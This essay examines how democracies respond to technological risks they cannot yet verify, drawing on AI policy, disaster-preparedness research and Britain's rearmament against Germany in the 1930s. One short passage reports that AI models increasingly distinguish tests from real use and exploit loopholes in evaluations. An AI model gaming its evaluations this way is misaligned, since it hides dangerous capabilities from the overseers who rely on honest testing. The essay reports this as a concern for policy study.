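# How democracies respond to slow-building technological risks they cannot yet verify

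## Why acting before proof is hard for a democracy

Governments sometimes have to decide about a danger years before anyone can show how large it is. A rival state may be building aircraft faster than outsiders can count them. A new laboratory technique might produce a dangerous organism. Gases collect in the atmosphere and do their harm decades later. Several democracies have faced such a decision about advanced AI since about 2023. In each case the danger is an *unverified risk*, meaning that there are reasons to take it seriously but no one has established its size or timing. In the meantime, governments see *warning signs*, observations that raise the probability of a serious danger without proving it.

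A government can make two kinds of error. A *missed danger* is a failure to act on a threat that proves real, and a *false alarm* is action taken at high cost against a threat that proves absent or small. Given the same evidence, a government that acts more readily will miss fewer dangers but have more false alarms. Better evidence reduces both errors, which makes waiting for it tempting, but waiting is risky because defences and precautions have a *lead time*, the delay between deciding on them and their taking effect. An air force needs factories and trained pilots before it has squadrons, and a regulator needs a statute and then people who understand the technology.

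*Defence* means spending that limits the damage if the danger arrives, such as on a levee or a vaccine stockpile. *Precaution* means limiting an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm, such as through a moratorium on a type of experiment. Taxpayers at large pay for a levee and few of them notice, whereas a moratorium restricts particular scientists or firms, who notice at once. An autocrat can order either measure on a hunch, which may well be wrong. An elected government has to find the money or the votes while parties, experts and the public still disagree about whether the danger exists.

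### What waiting costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain capability fast while evidence about the risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report is a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with contributions from over 100 experts, and it recommends no particular policy.

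Simple arithmetic shows what the choice between preparing now and waiting depends on. Suppose preparation costs 10 units, and the danger has a 20% chance of arriving and does 100 units of damage if it does. Preparing now would prevent 80 units of that damage. Waiting means preparing only once it is certain that the danger is real.

| Policy | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare now | 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 |
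| Never prepare | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Wait, and a late start still averts 80 | 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6 |
| Wait, and a late start averts only 30 | 0.2 × (10 + 70) = 16 |

Waiting is attractive because in four cases out of five the danger never comes, and the government saves the 10 it would have spent preparing. Whether that saving justifies waiting depends on how much damage a late start could still avert. If a late start averts an amount *L*, waiting costs 0.2 × (110 − *L*), which is less than 14 only when *L* is greater than 40. So two ministers can agree on the odds, the damage and the price of preparing, and still disagree about policy, because one thinks a crash programme would work in the time left and the other doesn't.

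The threshold rises with the odds. At a probability *p*, waiting is better only if a late start averts more than 90 − 10/*p*. At 50% that is 70 out of a possible 80, so the case for waiting weakens as warning signs accumulate, unless preparation also gets quicker. Below 12.5%, preparing now costs more than never preparing. Rushed programmes also tend to be expensive. If the late version costs 20 instead of 10, a late start must avert more than 50 at a probability of 20%.

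The example favors early action by assuming that a government acting before it understands the danger will prepare for the right thing. If an early measure averts a loss of only 50 because its designers misjudged the danger, the expected loss from acting now is 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20, no better than doing nothing. This is roughly the worry about entrenched interventions, and a bad rule that nobody repeals would do even more harm.

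The example also favors waiting because it assumes the government will eventually know for certain whether the danger is real. Suppose instead that it is waiting for a test that catches a real danger seven times in ten and gives a false alarm one time in ten when there is no danger. A government that follows the test will sometimes fail to prepare for a real danger and sometimes prepare for one that doesn't exist. With these error rates, a late start has to avert about 59, up from 40, before waiting is better than acting now. If the test catches fewer than about half of real dangers, waiting is worse than acting now even if the delay doesn't make the preparations any less effective, because an all-clear from such a weak test leaves the probability of danger above 12.5%, which is high enough to justify preparing anyway.

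Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

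### The precautionary principle and its critics

These calculations all require a probability, and for many unverified risks there is no generally accepted one. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to guide governments in such cases. In its mild form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger form, which a group of scientists and activists set out in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

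The argument for acting before proof is that a society can usually adopt a useful technology later if it delays, but cannot undo some harms. Some dangers can be conclusively demonstrated only by the harm itself, so demanding proof means accepting that harm once. The people who profit from an activity also often know most about it, and they have little reason to reduce doubt if doubt always counts in favour of carrying on.

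Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the standard objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator who holds back a drug until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease. Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids an activity, forbids regulating it, and forbids doing nothing, since each might cause serious harm. The principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, typically focusing on whatever is vivid or new. In the worked example, if the precaution has a 10% chance of causing a separate harm of 60, the expected cost of acting rises from 14 to 20, which eliminates the case for acting.

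Defenders of the precautionary principle have mostly replied by narrowing it. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner reserved it for cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and the alternatives include unacceptable outcomes. He also required the threats to be realistic. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), added a consistency test under which no version of the principle may recommend a precaution that the same version would rule out because of its side effects. Sunstein himself objected less to the mild form. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he proposed that governments give extra weight to avoiding the worst case while still considering the drawbacks of doing so.

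Sunstein's objection seems right against the strong form and fairly weak against these narrower ones. But the narrower forms require someone to judge which threats are realistic and which benefits are dispensable, and people disagree about both when a risk is unverified. A developer who expects AI to cure diseases, for example, will not agree that the forgone gains matter little. The mild form stops a government from treating the absence of proof as a sufficient excuse for inaction, but it doesn't determine how much to spend or what to forbid.

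### What voters reward

A government that gets this judgement right still has to win the next election. Natural disasters can be used to measure whether voters reward politicians for preparing, because storms and floods strike regardless of who is in office. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined US county records of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal spending by programme, and estimated disaster damage. They divided the spending into relief, which was mostly direct payments to people after a disaster (for lost crops, for example), and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training. They then estimated how the incumbent party's vote share changed with each kind of spending per person in the three years before an election. Their model controlled for each county's permanent leanings, the national swing in each year,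 the damage suffered and the party's previous result in the county, in effect comparing each county with itself at other elections.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion in damage a year.

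Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of the neglected spending by relating damage in each county to preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage in the following cycle. Nationally, a 1% increase would be $6.7 million of spending and about $49.4 million of avoided damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Adding the benefits in later cycles, discounted at 4% a year and assuming the projects depreciate by 6% a year, raised the estimate to about $15 for each dollar.

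That last figure is widely repeated but should be treated with some caution. It is an average over past projects, and the two researchers point out that if governments fund the most urgent work first, each further dollar prevents less damage. The estimate is also imprecise. A conventional 95% interval runs from under $2 to about $13 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle, so the evidence that this spending reduces damage is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

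Short memories do not seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness. Relief spending in the last year before an election won about as many votes as relief spending over three years. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, and neither did the largest ones. Voters did respond to who received the money. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness money paid directly to them.

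A *focusing event*, a sudden and visible event that pushes a problem to the top of the political agenda, can change the incentives for a while. In January 2005 experts were already warning of catastrophic floods in California's Central Valley. Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans that August. California's voters then approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named flood protection as the top concern. (The two polls asked slightly different questions, but hardly different enough to explain the drop.) New Orleans had already had a focusing event in 1965, Hurricane Betsy. The federal government then began a programme of better levees, due for completion in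 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Katrina struck.

Focusing events can also prompt an excessive response. Healy and Malhotra mention airline security after the September 11, 2001 attacks as a field where voters may have rewarded too much preparation. The security measures were highly visible, and people remembered why they had been introduced.

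Later researchers have accepted the election results more readily than the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that what voters reward in elections may differ from what they want. In two large national surveys, they found large majorities for more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents favoured hypothetical candidates who spent on it. Many brought up prevention before the interviewers did. Such surveys encourage people to sound prudent, so actual ballots are stronger evidence, and measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other measures did. But ballot measures ask voters about the policy directly, which ordinary elections don't do, and successful prevention, such as a levee that holds, isn't reported in the news.

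In an earlier survey, *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave preparation 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, while Gilens and colleagues stress that it is far above the share governments give. Preparedness received about 6% of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2004. Surprisingly, respondents who had lived through disasters were no keener on preparation than anyone else. Telling respondents that preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion had only a modest effect, raising their allocation to preparation by about $5 million. These results hint that people learn less about policy from disasters than politicians tend to hope.

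Voters may discount disaster preparedness because they expect it to fail. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) studied villagers in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. He showed them pairs of invented parliamentary candidates whose records on flood policy varied at random. Villagers favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness, but valued the two about equally when told that the effort had succeeded. Hartmann also cites a formal model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) in which voters distrust spending on prevention because politicians know better than they do whether a project is needed, and corrupt politicians can profit from it. He found no sign that corruption explained the villagers' doubts in Malawi.

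Voters seem willing to pay for preparation when someone shows them that it works, which is hard to do for an unverified risk. A Malawian farmer who has seen many floods can judge a drainage channel, but nobody can point to a past case in which a defence stopped a danger that has never arrived.

### Why divided governments respond late

Some of the failure lies with the officials who interpret public opinion and act on it, not only with voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research on US state legislators who wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. The fullest theory of failure among officials comes from the study of war. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, used the term *underbalancing* for a state's failure to respond adequately, or at all, to a dangerous rival. He was criticizing structural realism, the school of international relations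 that treats states as coherent actors and expects them to meet a threat with arms or alliances. He argued that many states are far from coherent, and in the book that followed in 2006, he traced the failure to four features of domestic politics.

Elite consensus, in Schweller's sense, is the extent to which leaders agree that something is a problem, what kind of problem it is, and how to remedy it. Without it, every proposal to act reopens the debate over whether there is a problem at all. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) provides a current example by comparing three influential texts on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict controls. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as the obstacle to an age of abundance. The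 Distributed AI Research Institute sets aside both futures to focus on the communities that technology harms today. Manifestos exaggerate, and most officials hold views somewhere between these, but the three texts disagree on every element of elite consensus.

Leaders who agree about a threat may still lack cohesion, belonging to factions so hostile that each first asks who at home would gain from a response. Luke Herrington, who reviewed the book for E-International Relations, recounts Schweller's example of France facing Germany after 1877. Republicans and anticlericals resisted military spending partly because they feared that a stronger army would help royalists and the Church return to power. After 1898 the royalists and the Church lost their influence, the economy grew quickly, and France began to balance against Germany much as realists would predict.

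In Schweller's account, elite consensus and elite cohesion mainly affect whether a state is willing to act, while social cohesion and government vulnerability affect whether it can raise the resources. Citizens who feel little solidarity with one another resist sacrifices for a common defence. A vulnerable government lacks the legitimacy to demand taxes or service, and its leaders may fear the people they would have to mobilise. Democracies have an added handicap because many actors hold a veto and each takes time to persuade. Schweller's most famous case is Britain in the 1930s.

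The theory is open to an obvious charge of hindsight, and R. McKay Stangler, reviewing the book for E-International Relations, doubts that Schweller escapes it. By definition, a state underbalances when it fails to respond properly to a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", and historians usually know who deserved that description only once the war has come. Schweller concedes that it is tricky to infer intentions from behaviour at the time, but maintains that his framework works in real time as well, which did not persuade Stangler. Stangler also noted that Schweller denies Neville Chamberlain's judgement of Hitler was naive, then a paragraph later accuses Chamberlain of hubris for thinking he knew Hitler's intentions. Both reviewers admired the book overall, and both found its South American case, the war of Paraguay against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s, the least convincing.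 Herrington thought Schweller had the case backwards, because it was Paraguay's larger neighbours that failed to balance.

The criticism that Schweller relies on hindsight matters most for unverified risks. He picked cases in which the danger was real, so division and delay appear in them only as faults. But a divided cabinet and a reluctant public will delay any expensive response, including one to a danger that doesn't exist, and in that case the delay keeps the country from acting on a false alarm. A fair judgment of a slow government depends on what its members could have known when they decided and how much time they had left.

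## Britain's rearmament against Germany, 1932 to 1939

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded his colleagues to extend this Ten Year Rule daily, so that the ten years never ran out. The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, and seven years later Britain introduced peacetime conscription for the first time. Between those dates ministers reconsidered rearmament almost every year and usually approved more of it. Historians disagree about whether they knew enough to approve much more.

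### Dropping the Ten Year Rule

When the cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in March 1932, Hitler was not yet in power, and the immediate worry was Japan, which had invaded Manchuria the previous autumn. Britain had left the gold standard six months before, and the cabinet added that the services must not spend more "without regard to the very serious financial and economic situation", according to *The fourth arm of defence*, an article by the economics writer Duncan Weldon in Engelsberg Ideas. A world disarmament conference had also just opened in Geneva. To set an example on disarmament, successive governments had held back a modest 1923 programme to add air squadrons, which was still a fifth short of its total in 1932, according to a speech in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Army spending fell to its interwar low in the year after the rule ended.

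The spending totals below and the shares of national output up to 1934/5 come from *Interwar* (2019), a chapter in Jonathan Fennell's history of the British and Commonwealth armies. The shares for 1937/8 and 1938/9 are Weldon's. Shares marked "about" are rough estimates from the spending totals and the trend in output.

| Financial year (April to March) | Defence spending, £ million | Share of national output |
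| --- | --- | --- |
| 1931/2 | 107.3 | 2.8% |
| 1932/3 | 103.0 | 2.8% |
| 1933/4 | 107.9 | 2.8% |
| 1934/5 | 113.9 | 2.8% |
| 1935/6 | 136.9 | about 3.2% |
| 1936/7 | 186.1 | about 4% |
| 1937/8 | 262.1 | 5.5% |
| 1938/9 | 382.5 | 7.7% |
| 1939/40 (war from September) | 719.0 | about 14% |

Some accounts give lower shares for the later years. The journalist and historian Phil Tinline (2026), in *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s*, gives 3.8% for 1937, and the data series *UK Defence Spending Since World War II* gives 4.55% for 1939. Both figures probably exclude money the government borrowed for defence.

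Fennell points out that Britain spent nearly as large a share of output on defence in the 1920s as in the years before 1914, so it had not really disarmed. But in 1934, the first full year after Hitler took office, German military spending rose more than fivefold, while British spending rose by 6%. By 1938 Germany was spending 23 times as much as in 1933, and Britain not quite four times as much. Germany started from a much lower base, though. The French War Ministry put its 1928 spending at barely 28% of Britain's.

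### The 1934 report and Chamberlain's changes

Germany left the disarmament conference and the League of Nations in October 1933. That month, as the heads of the three services prepared their annual review, the Foreign Office told them that the international situation had deteriorated markedly. The government then asked a small committee of service chiefs and officials to work out what the forces lacked. Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935) records an account of this process by Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader in Ramsay MacDonald's coalition National Government, who succeeded MacDonald as prime minister in June 1935.

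In February 1934, the Defence Requirements Committee named Germany as Britain's "ultimate" potential enemy and recommended repairing the worst deficiencies in Britain's defences within five years. It wanted the army to have an expeditionary force of five mechanised divisions to fight on the Continent, backed by fourteen divisions of part-time soldiers. Hitler had been in office for thirteen months, and Germany still had an officially tiny army and no declared air force. The committee was therefore recommending defence against an unverified risk, and it correctly identified Germany as the source.

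Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor, agreed that Britain needed troops it could send abroad to stop Germany from taking Belgium and the Netherlands. But according to Fennell, he thought the Germans would need more than five years to prepare for war, and he proposed giving the army longer to complete its programme. Ministers roughly halved the £40 million the committee had wanted for the army. They gave the home air force more than the committee had asked for, because they hoped bombers would deter Germany more cheaply than soldiers. In July, Baldwin announced about 40 new squadrons over five years.

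Chamberlain's forecast was almost exactly right, since war came five and a half years after the report. But it was a poor reason to slow the army programme, because divisions take a long time to prepare and a programme of more than five years would be unfinished when the forecast period ended. In February 1939 the cabinet approved an expeditionary force of six regular divisions, close to what the committee had proposed in 1934.

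### Counting a secret air force

In March 1934 Baldwin promised that in the air Britain would "no longer be in a position inferior to any country within striking distance". The pledge reassured his critics, but it tied British policy to the size of Germany's air force, which nobody in London could measure. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force, so Germany published no figures for one. Even with good spies, the British could have disagreed about which aircraft to count. A country's *first-line* aircraft are those in fighting squadrons, but it also keeps others for training and for replacing losses. Germany also had fast mail planes that mechanics could convert into bombers.

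On 28 November 1934 Churchill, by then a Conservative backbencher, asserted in the Commons that Germany's illegal air force was fast approaching equality with Britain's (Hansard, 1934). He predicted that if both countries kept to their existing programmes, the German force would be at least as strong within a year, nearly 50% stronger by the end of 1936 and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He had sent Baldwin his main points in advance and invited him to correct them.

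Baldwin called Germany "a dark continent". His best sources put its military aircraft of all kinds at between 600 and 1,000, and the French government said 1,100. Britain had 880 in its first line alone, 560 of them at home. He estimated that Germany's real strength was less than half of Britain's strength in Europe, and that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50% a year later. He refused to forecast 1937. He also mentioned a public warning sign, the German air budget, which had risen from 43 million marks to 78 million and then 210 million in two years. The German government had said the money was for airlines and civil defence.

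Baldwin withdrew his forecast six months later, on 22 May 1935. He still believed the figure he had given for November, but he told the Commons that about the future "I was completely wrong". According to Hansard, he explained that there had been many rumours about German production but no facts. The only facts he had now came from Hitler, who had told the Foreign Secretary in March that Germany had reached parity with Britain. German officials then specified 800 to 850 first-line aircraft. Historians generally think that Hitler was exaggerating, which he had good reason to do, so the government may have relied on an inflated figure to correct its underestimate. It set a new target of about 1,500 first-line aircraft. TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN* (1935) reported that Britain had 580 at the time and was to reach the target by March 1937.

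Wesley Wark's study of British intelligence on Germany, *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), found that the official forecast had been too low because the Air Ministry expected the Germans to build an air force the way the RAF would, slowly and with an eye to quality. Baldwin reasoned the same way in November 1934. He said that it took about three years to train a mechanic, and a year to teach a military pilot to fly before he even began on gunnery and navigation, so a country starting from nothing must be some time behind. This was a sensible way to judge how efficient the German air force would be, but a bad way to predict its size, because Germany was willing to field aircraft before it had a balanced force to support them.

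Churchill was nearer the truth about the direction and speed of German expansion, though not necessarily about the totals. In November 1936 he estimated that Germany had at least 1,500 first-line aircraft against a British home force of at most 960, almost exactly the ratio he had predicted two years earlier. Baldwin replied that the German figure was definitely too high. Neither man could prove his case in public, and backbenchers had little evidence for judging between them. In May 1935, MacDonald had declined to publish a comparison of the two air forces in the form an MP requested (Hansard, 1935).

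### What voters would have accepted

On 12 November 1936, Baldwin told the House of Commons, with what he called "appalling frankness", that rearmament had started slowly because voters would not have accepted anything faster. He reminded the House that the government had lost the safe London seat of East Fulham in a by-election in October 1933 "on no issue but the pacifist". He said he could think of nothing that would have made defeat more certain than calling an election then and saying that Germany was rearming and Britain must too. By waiting until 1935, he argued, he had won a mandate that no one would have believed possible a year before.

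The East Fulham by-election was a shock, turning a Conservative majority of about 14,500 into a Labour majority of about 4,800 (Baldwin remembered 7,000). The Labour candidate, John Wilmot, accused his opponent of wanting war, and Germany had left the disarmament conference eleven days before the poll. But the 1931 landslide had given the Conservatives many majorities that they could not hope to keep, and they lost ground heavily in other by-elections where disarmament mattered less. Historians who re-examined the local campaign in the 1970s found that housing and unemployment had been prominent too. A single by-election can't separate these causes, but the result gave a party leader reason to fear that supporting rearmament would lose votes.

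The Peace Ballot of 1934–35 is better evidence, and its results were less pacifist than its name suggests. The League of Nations Union, a large pressure group, sent volunteers door to door with five questions. About 11.6 million people answered, well over a third of British adults. More than 90% favoured an all-round reduction of armaments by international agreement, and over 80% favoured abolishing military aircraft on the same terms. The last question was whether other nations should combine to stop an aggressor. About 87% supported using economic measures, and 59% supported using military measures if necessary. Another 20% opposed military measures, and most of the rest gave no answer on them.

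Supporters of the League were the most likely to take part in the Peace Ballot, and it included no question about what Britain should do if Germany refused to disarm. Still, nearly three times as many respondents accepted a collective war against an aggressor as rejected one. A government might have won considerable support for rearmament by presenting it as a contribution to the League. Baldwin made this case in 1935, telling the Commons in May that British weakness had disheartened peace-loving nations and that rearming would strengthen collective security.

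Baldwin fought the general election of November 1935 on much the same basis and won a majority of more than 240 seats. But he also told voters, "I give you my word there will be no great armaments". The result shows that the public would accept a moderate programme from a leader who reassured them, but not how they would have responded if a leader had alarmed them and proposed a large one. No opinion polls exist for these years that could show this.

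Baldwin's speech is weak evidence about the voters, because he was defending his record three years after the event, against a critic who had just accused him of wasting those years. The election he said he would have lost was a hypothetical one in 1933 or 1934, but many people have misread the speech as a confession that he hid the need for rearmament in order to win in 1935. His argument also has a weakness, which Churchill had identified an hour or so earlier. Churchill said that the government already had an enormous majority, and that its duty to protect the country needed no mandate. Some of the most useful early steps were also cheap. Churchill said that a "couple of millions" spent on machine tools and other preparatory work before the 1935 election would have saved many months without raising a serious political issue at home or abroad. Baldwin noted that the sum was modest but did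 not explain why public opinion had ruled it out.

### Trade, emergency powers and the fear of militarism

After the government won the election, the cabinet approved a much larger programme in February 1936. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, describes air expansion until then as mostly for show, with a first line that looked impressive on paper but had thin reserves. The new plan, Scheme F, called for more than 8,000 aircraft in three years, including the Hurricane and the Spitfire, and for much larger reserves. The government's one condition was that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade.

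Chamberlain was the condition's main defender. In late 1936 he wrote to his sister that if Britain followed Churchill's advice and sacrificed its commerce to arms, "we should inflict a certain injury upon our trade" that would take generations to heal. Tinline, who quotes the letter, adds that Chamberlain did not think war was imminent. His argument was partly military. Germany might win a short war, but Britain and France could expect to win a long one, since they could buy food and raw materials abroad as long as their credit lasted. The Treasury called finance the fourth arm of defence, after the navy, army and air force. If Britain had spent its reserves and lost its export markets before the fighting began, it would have lost its main advantage.

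Churchill thought that the country might not survive long enough to use it. In July 1936 he suggested proclaiming a state of "emergency preparations", under which as much as 30% of industrial capacity might go to arms, even if people had to give up some everyday comforts. He wanted a Ministry of Supply with legal powers to direct manufacturers. In the November debate he told the Commons about a British firm that had turned down a French order for gun-lathe bearings and taken a German order for rolling mills, then discovered that the French order was really for the British government's arsenal at Woolwich. Baldwin replied that compulsory powers would have to cover all of industry and would cause so much uncertainty that production might slow down at first.

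According to the official history, ministers never measured precisely how much faster rearmament might harm trade, nor took account of the large resources still lying idle. Well over a million people were out of work. But few of them were the toolmakers and skilled engineers that aircraft factories lacked, and extra orders would have faced the same delays as existing ones. The fear of damaging business confidence also had some basis. In April 1937 Chamberlain proposed a tax on the growth of company profits to help pay for defence, and the City reacted with such hostility that the government replaced it with a simpler, milder tax.

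By then the Treasury no longer insisted on paying for rearmament entirely out of taxes. In February 1937 the government announced that it expected to spend at least £1,500 million on defence over five years and would borrow up to £400 million of it. The Council on Geostrategy notes that the first issue of bonds was under-subscribed and that the Bank of England had to step in. In 1939 Parliament doubled the borrowing limit to £800 million.

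In November 1934 the Labour Party objected, in an amendment to Churchill's motion, that more arms would revive international rivalry and hinder peace through the League. Many in the party also did not trust a Conservative-led government with a larger army. At the 1936 conference, Tinline writes, Hugh Dalton argued for rearming because breaking treaties was becoming "a daily Fascist habit", while the party leader, Clement Attlee, warned that militarism could bring fascism to Britain.

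Labour MPs had voted every year against the spending estimates for the armed forces. In July 1937, after a year of civil war in Spain, Hugh Dalton persuaded them by 45 votes to 39 to abstain instead, and in October the party conference endorsed rearmament by about eight to one. Labour still opposed Chamberlain's foreign policy, and in April 1939 it voted against conscription. But after the summer of 1937, the government could no longer blame the opposition if it failed to spend more on arms. The remaining limits were self-imposed, including the rule that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade, which stayed in force until March 1938.

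### Why radar and fighters came first

Many of these quarrels did not extend to air defence. In a November 1932 speech, reprinted as *The Air Threat*, Baldwin had warned the public that "the bomber will always get through". He was right at the time, because fighters on patrol could not cover the whole coast, and fighters on the ground could not climb in time to meet bombers that nobody had seen coming.

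In early 1935 a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard began looking for ways to improve air defence for the Air Ministry. Robert Watson-Watt, a radio researcher, calculated that an aircraft should reflect enough of a radio signal for a receiver to detect it. Hugh Dowding, the officer in charge of RAF research, wanted a demonstration before he spent money on the idea. On 26 February a bomber flew back and forth through the beam of a BBC transmitter near Daventry, and a receiver in a van detected it at a distance of about eight miles. About £10,000 in initial funding soon followed, and by the end of the year the government had approved the first five stations of a coastal chain.

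Anyone in the van could verify that the receiver had detected a bomber, although no one knew for certain how many bombers Germany had. Radar was also cheap and secret at first, so developing it needed no mandate and did not disrupt exports. And people who disagreed about much else could agree on defending cities. In the November 1934 debate, Churchill had asked for the strongest possible research effort against air attack. Two years later James Milner, a Labour MP, called the government's bombers provocative and asked for more fighters, searchlights and anti-aircraft guns instead.

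Most of the RAF's leaders believed that the only real defence was to bomb the enemy harder, and in 1934 the plan was for two bombers to each fighter. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, recommended giving fighters priority instead. He argued that Britain needed only to survive a German attack at the start of a war, not to defeat Germany immediately. Fighters were also much cheaper than heavy bombers, which suited the Treasury. The Air Staff protested, but the cabinet sided with Inskip.

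Exaggerated fears of bombing also helped. Wark found that by then British intelligence had swung from underestimating German air power to overestimating it. After being caught out in 1935, analysts tended to assume the worst about German numbers and efficiency, and above all that Germany was planning a "knock-out blow" against London. But in September 1938 General Hellmuth Felmy, whom the Luftwaffe had asked to study a war with Britain, reported that a decisive air campaign was impossible with the forces available. His bombers would have had to fly a long way from airfields in Germany, with small loads and no fighter escort.

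The casualty forecasts were less accurate than the aircraft estimates. In 1934 Churchill expected a week or ten days of heavy bombing to kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people in London and drive three or four million into the countryside. Official planners expected worse, and Richard Titmuss described their method in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), his official history of the wartime social services. They derived a rate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs from a few German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. By 1937 they expected about 600 tons a day for 60 days, which implies 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 deaths. Enemy action killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war.

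Each number in that calculation was a guess, but multiplying them made the result look like a finding. The estimate gave air defence first claim on money in 1938, which served Britain well in 1940. But it also made it seem that war over Czechoslovakia would destroy London, and strengthened Chamberlain's determination to reach a settlement with Hitler at Munich. The official history says only that the danger from the air came to seem "if anything greater than the war was to prove".

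### Supply and conscription, 1938 to 1939

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and within weeks the cabinet allowed military orders to take priority over civilian ones. Scheme F was two-thirds of the way through its term, and the factories had delivered 4,500 of its 8,000 aircraft. About 3,000 of those were older designs ordered under earlier programmes. Industrial capacity now limited aircraft production at least as much as money did, and lifting restrictions on orders did not by itself add capacity. At the time of Munich that September, by Weldon's count, only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern aircraft. A year later there were 39 squadrons, 26 of them with Hurricanes or Spitfires, and the radar chain was working.

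The army's expansion had to wait until Hitler showed more clearly what he wanted. Until 1939 he had claimed only lands with German-speaking majorities, and people who wished to could believe that he would stop once he had those. On 15 March 1939 he occupied Prague, which came very close to settling the question of his intentions, as counts of aircraft never had. On 29 March the cabinet doubled the part-time Territorial Army, and on 19 April it approved plans to equip 32 divisions. It announced a Ministry of Supply the next day and conscription the week after. Ministers had argued for three years that a Ministry of Supply would wreck confidence in industry, but they dropped the argument within about five weeks of the occupation because they now believed that war was close.

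Fennell's figures show how late rearmament came to the army. By September 1939 Germany had built 3,890 armoured vehicles and Britain 146. The regular divisions that went to France were short of specialist weapons, ammunition and radios. RAF spending in 1938/9 was more than seven times its level of four years earlier, while the army's had only tripled.

### Culpable delay or defensible economy

*Guilty Men*, published in July 1940 by three journalists writing as "Cato", weeks after the evacuation from Dunkirk, blamed Baldwin, Chamberlain and their colleagues for sending soldiers to fight without enough tanks or aircraft. Churchill made much the same charge, with far more authority, in his memoirs in 1948. Some later historians, such as R. A. C. Parker in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), have argued that Chamberlain rejected real alternatives. The official history is more sympathetic to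 the ministers but concludes that they allowed too little money to deter Germany or to prepare fully for war.

Historians began to defend the government's policy after its papers were opened in the late 1960s. George Peden's *British Rearmament and the Treasury* (1979) showed that Treasury control had forced the services to make choices, often good ones. Rationing money protected fighters and radar at the expense of projects that would have mattered less. Fennell adds that Britain and France were catching up fast. They built 1,412 tanks to Germany's 558 in the first half of 1940, and built aircraft at twice the German rate from January to May. He reports a consensus that the Allies had enough equipment to avoid defeat in 1940, which would mean that France fell mainly because of how they used it.

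The two sides are partly talking about different things. For aircraft, the early delay did little harm. The official history says that the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with types that were about to become obsolete, and a crash programme in 1934 would have bought many biplanes. Delay mattered more for factories and machine tools, because a plant that made biplanes could later have made Spitfires. It also mattered more for the army. In both cases an earlier start would have been useful under almost any forecast of German strength, and for the machine tools it would have cost little.

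The government's record is hardest to defend in 1936 and 1937. Before the 1935 election, ministers could point to thin evidence, a fragile economy and a public that still hoped for disarmament. Afterwards they had a mandate, German troops had marched into the Rhineland, and ministers knew that their earlier forecasts had been too low. Yet they went on protecting normal trade for two more years. In December 1938 the Cabinet Secretary judged that nothing much was wrong with the scale of the preparations, but added, "I wish we had started rearming a year earlier". That seems about right, and it is a milder criticism than the one in *Guilty Men*.

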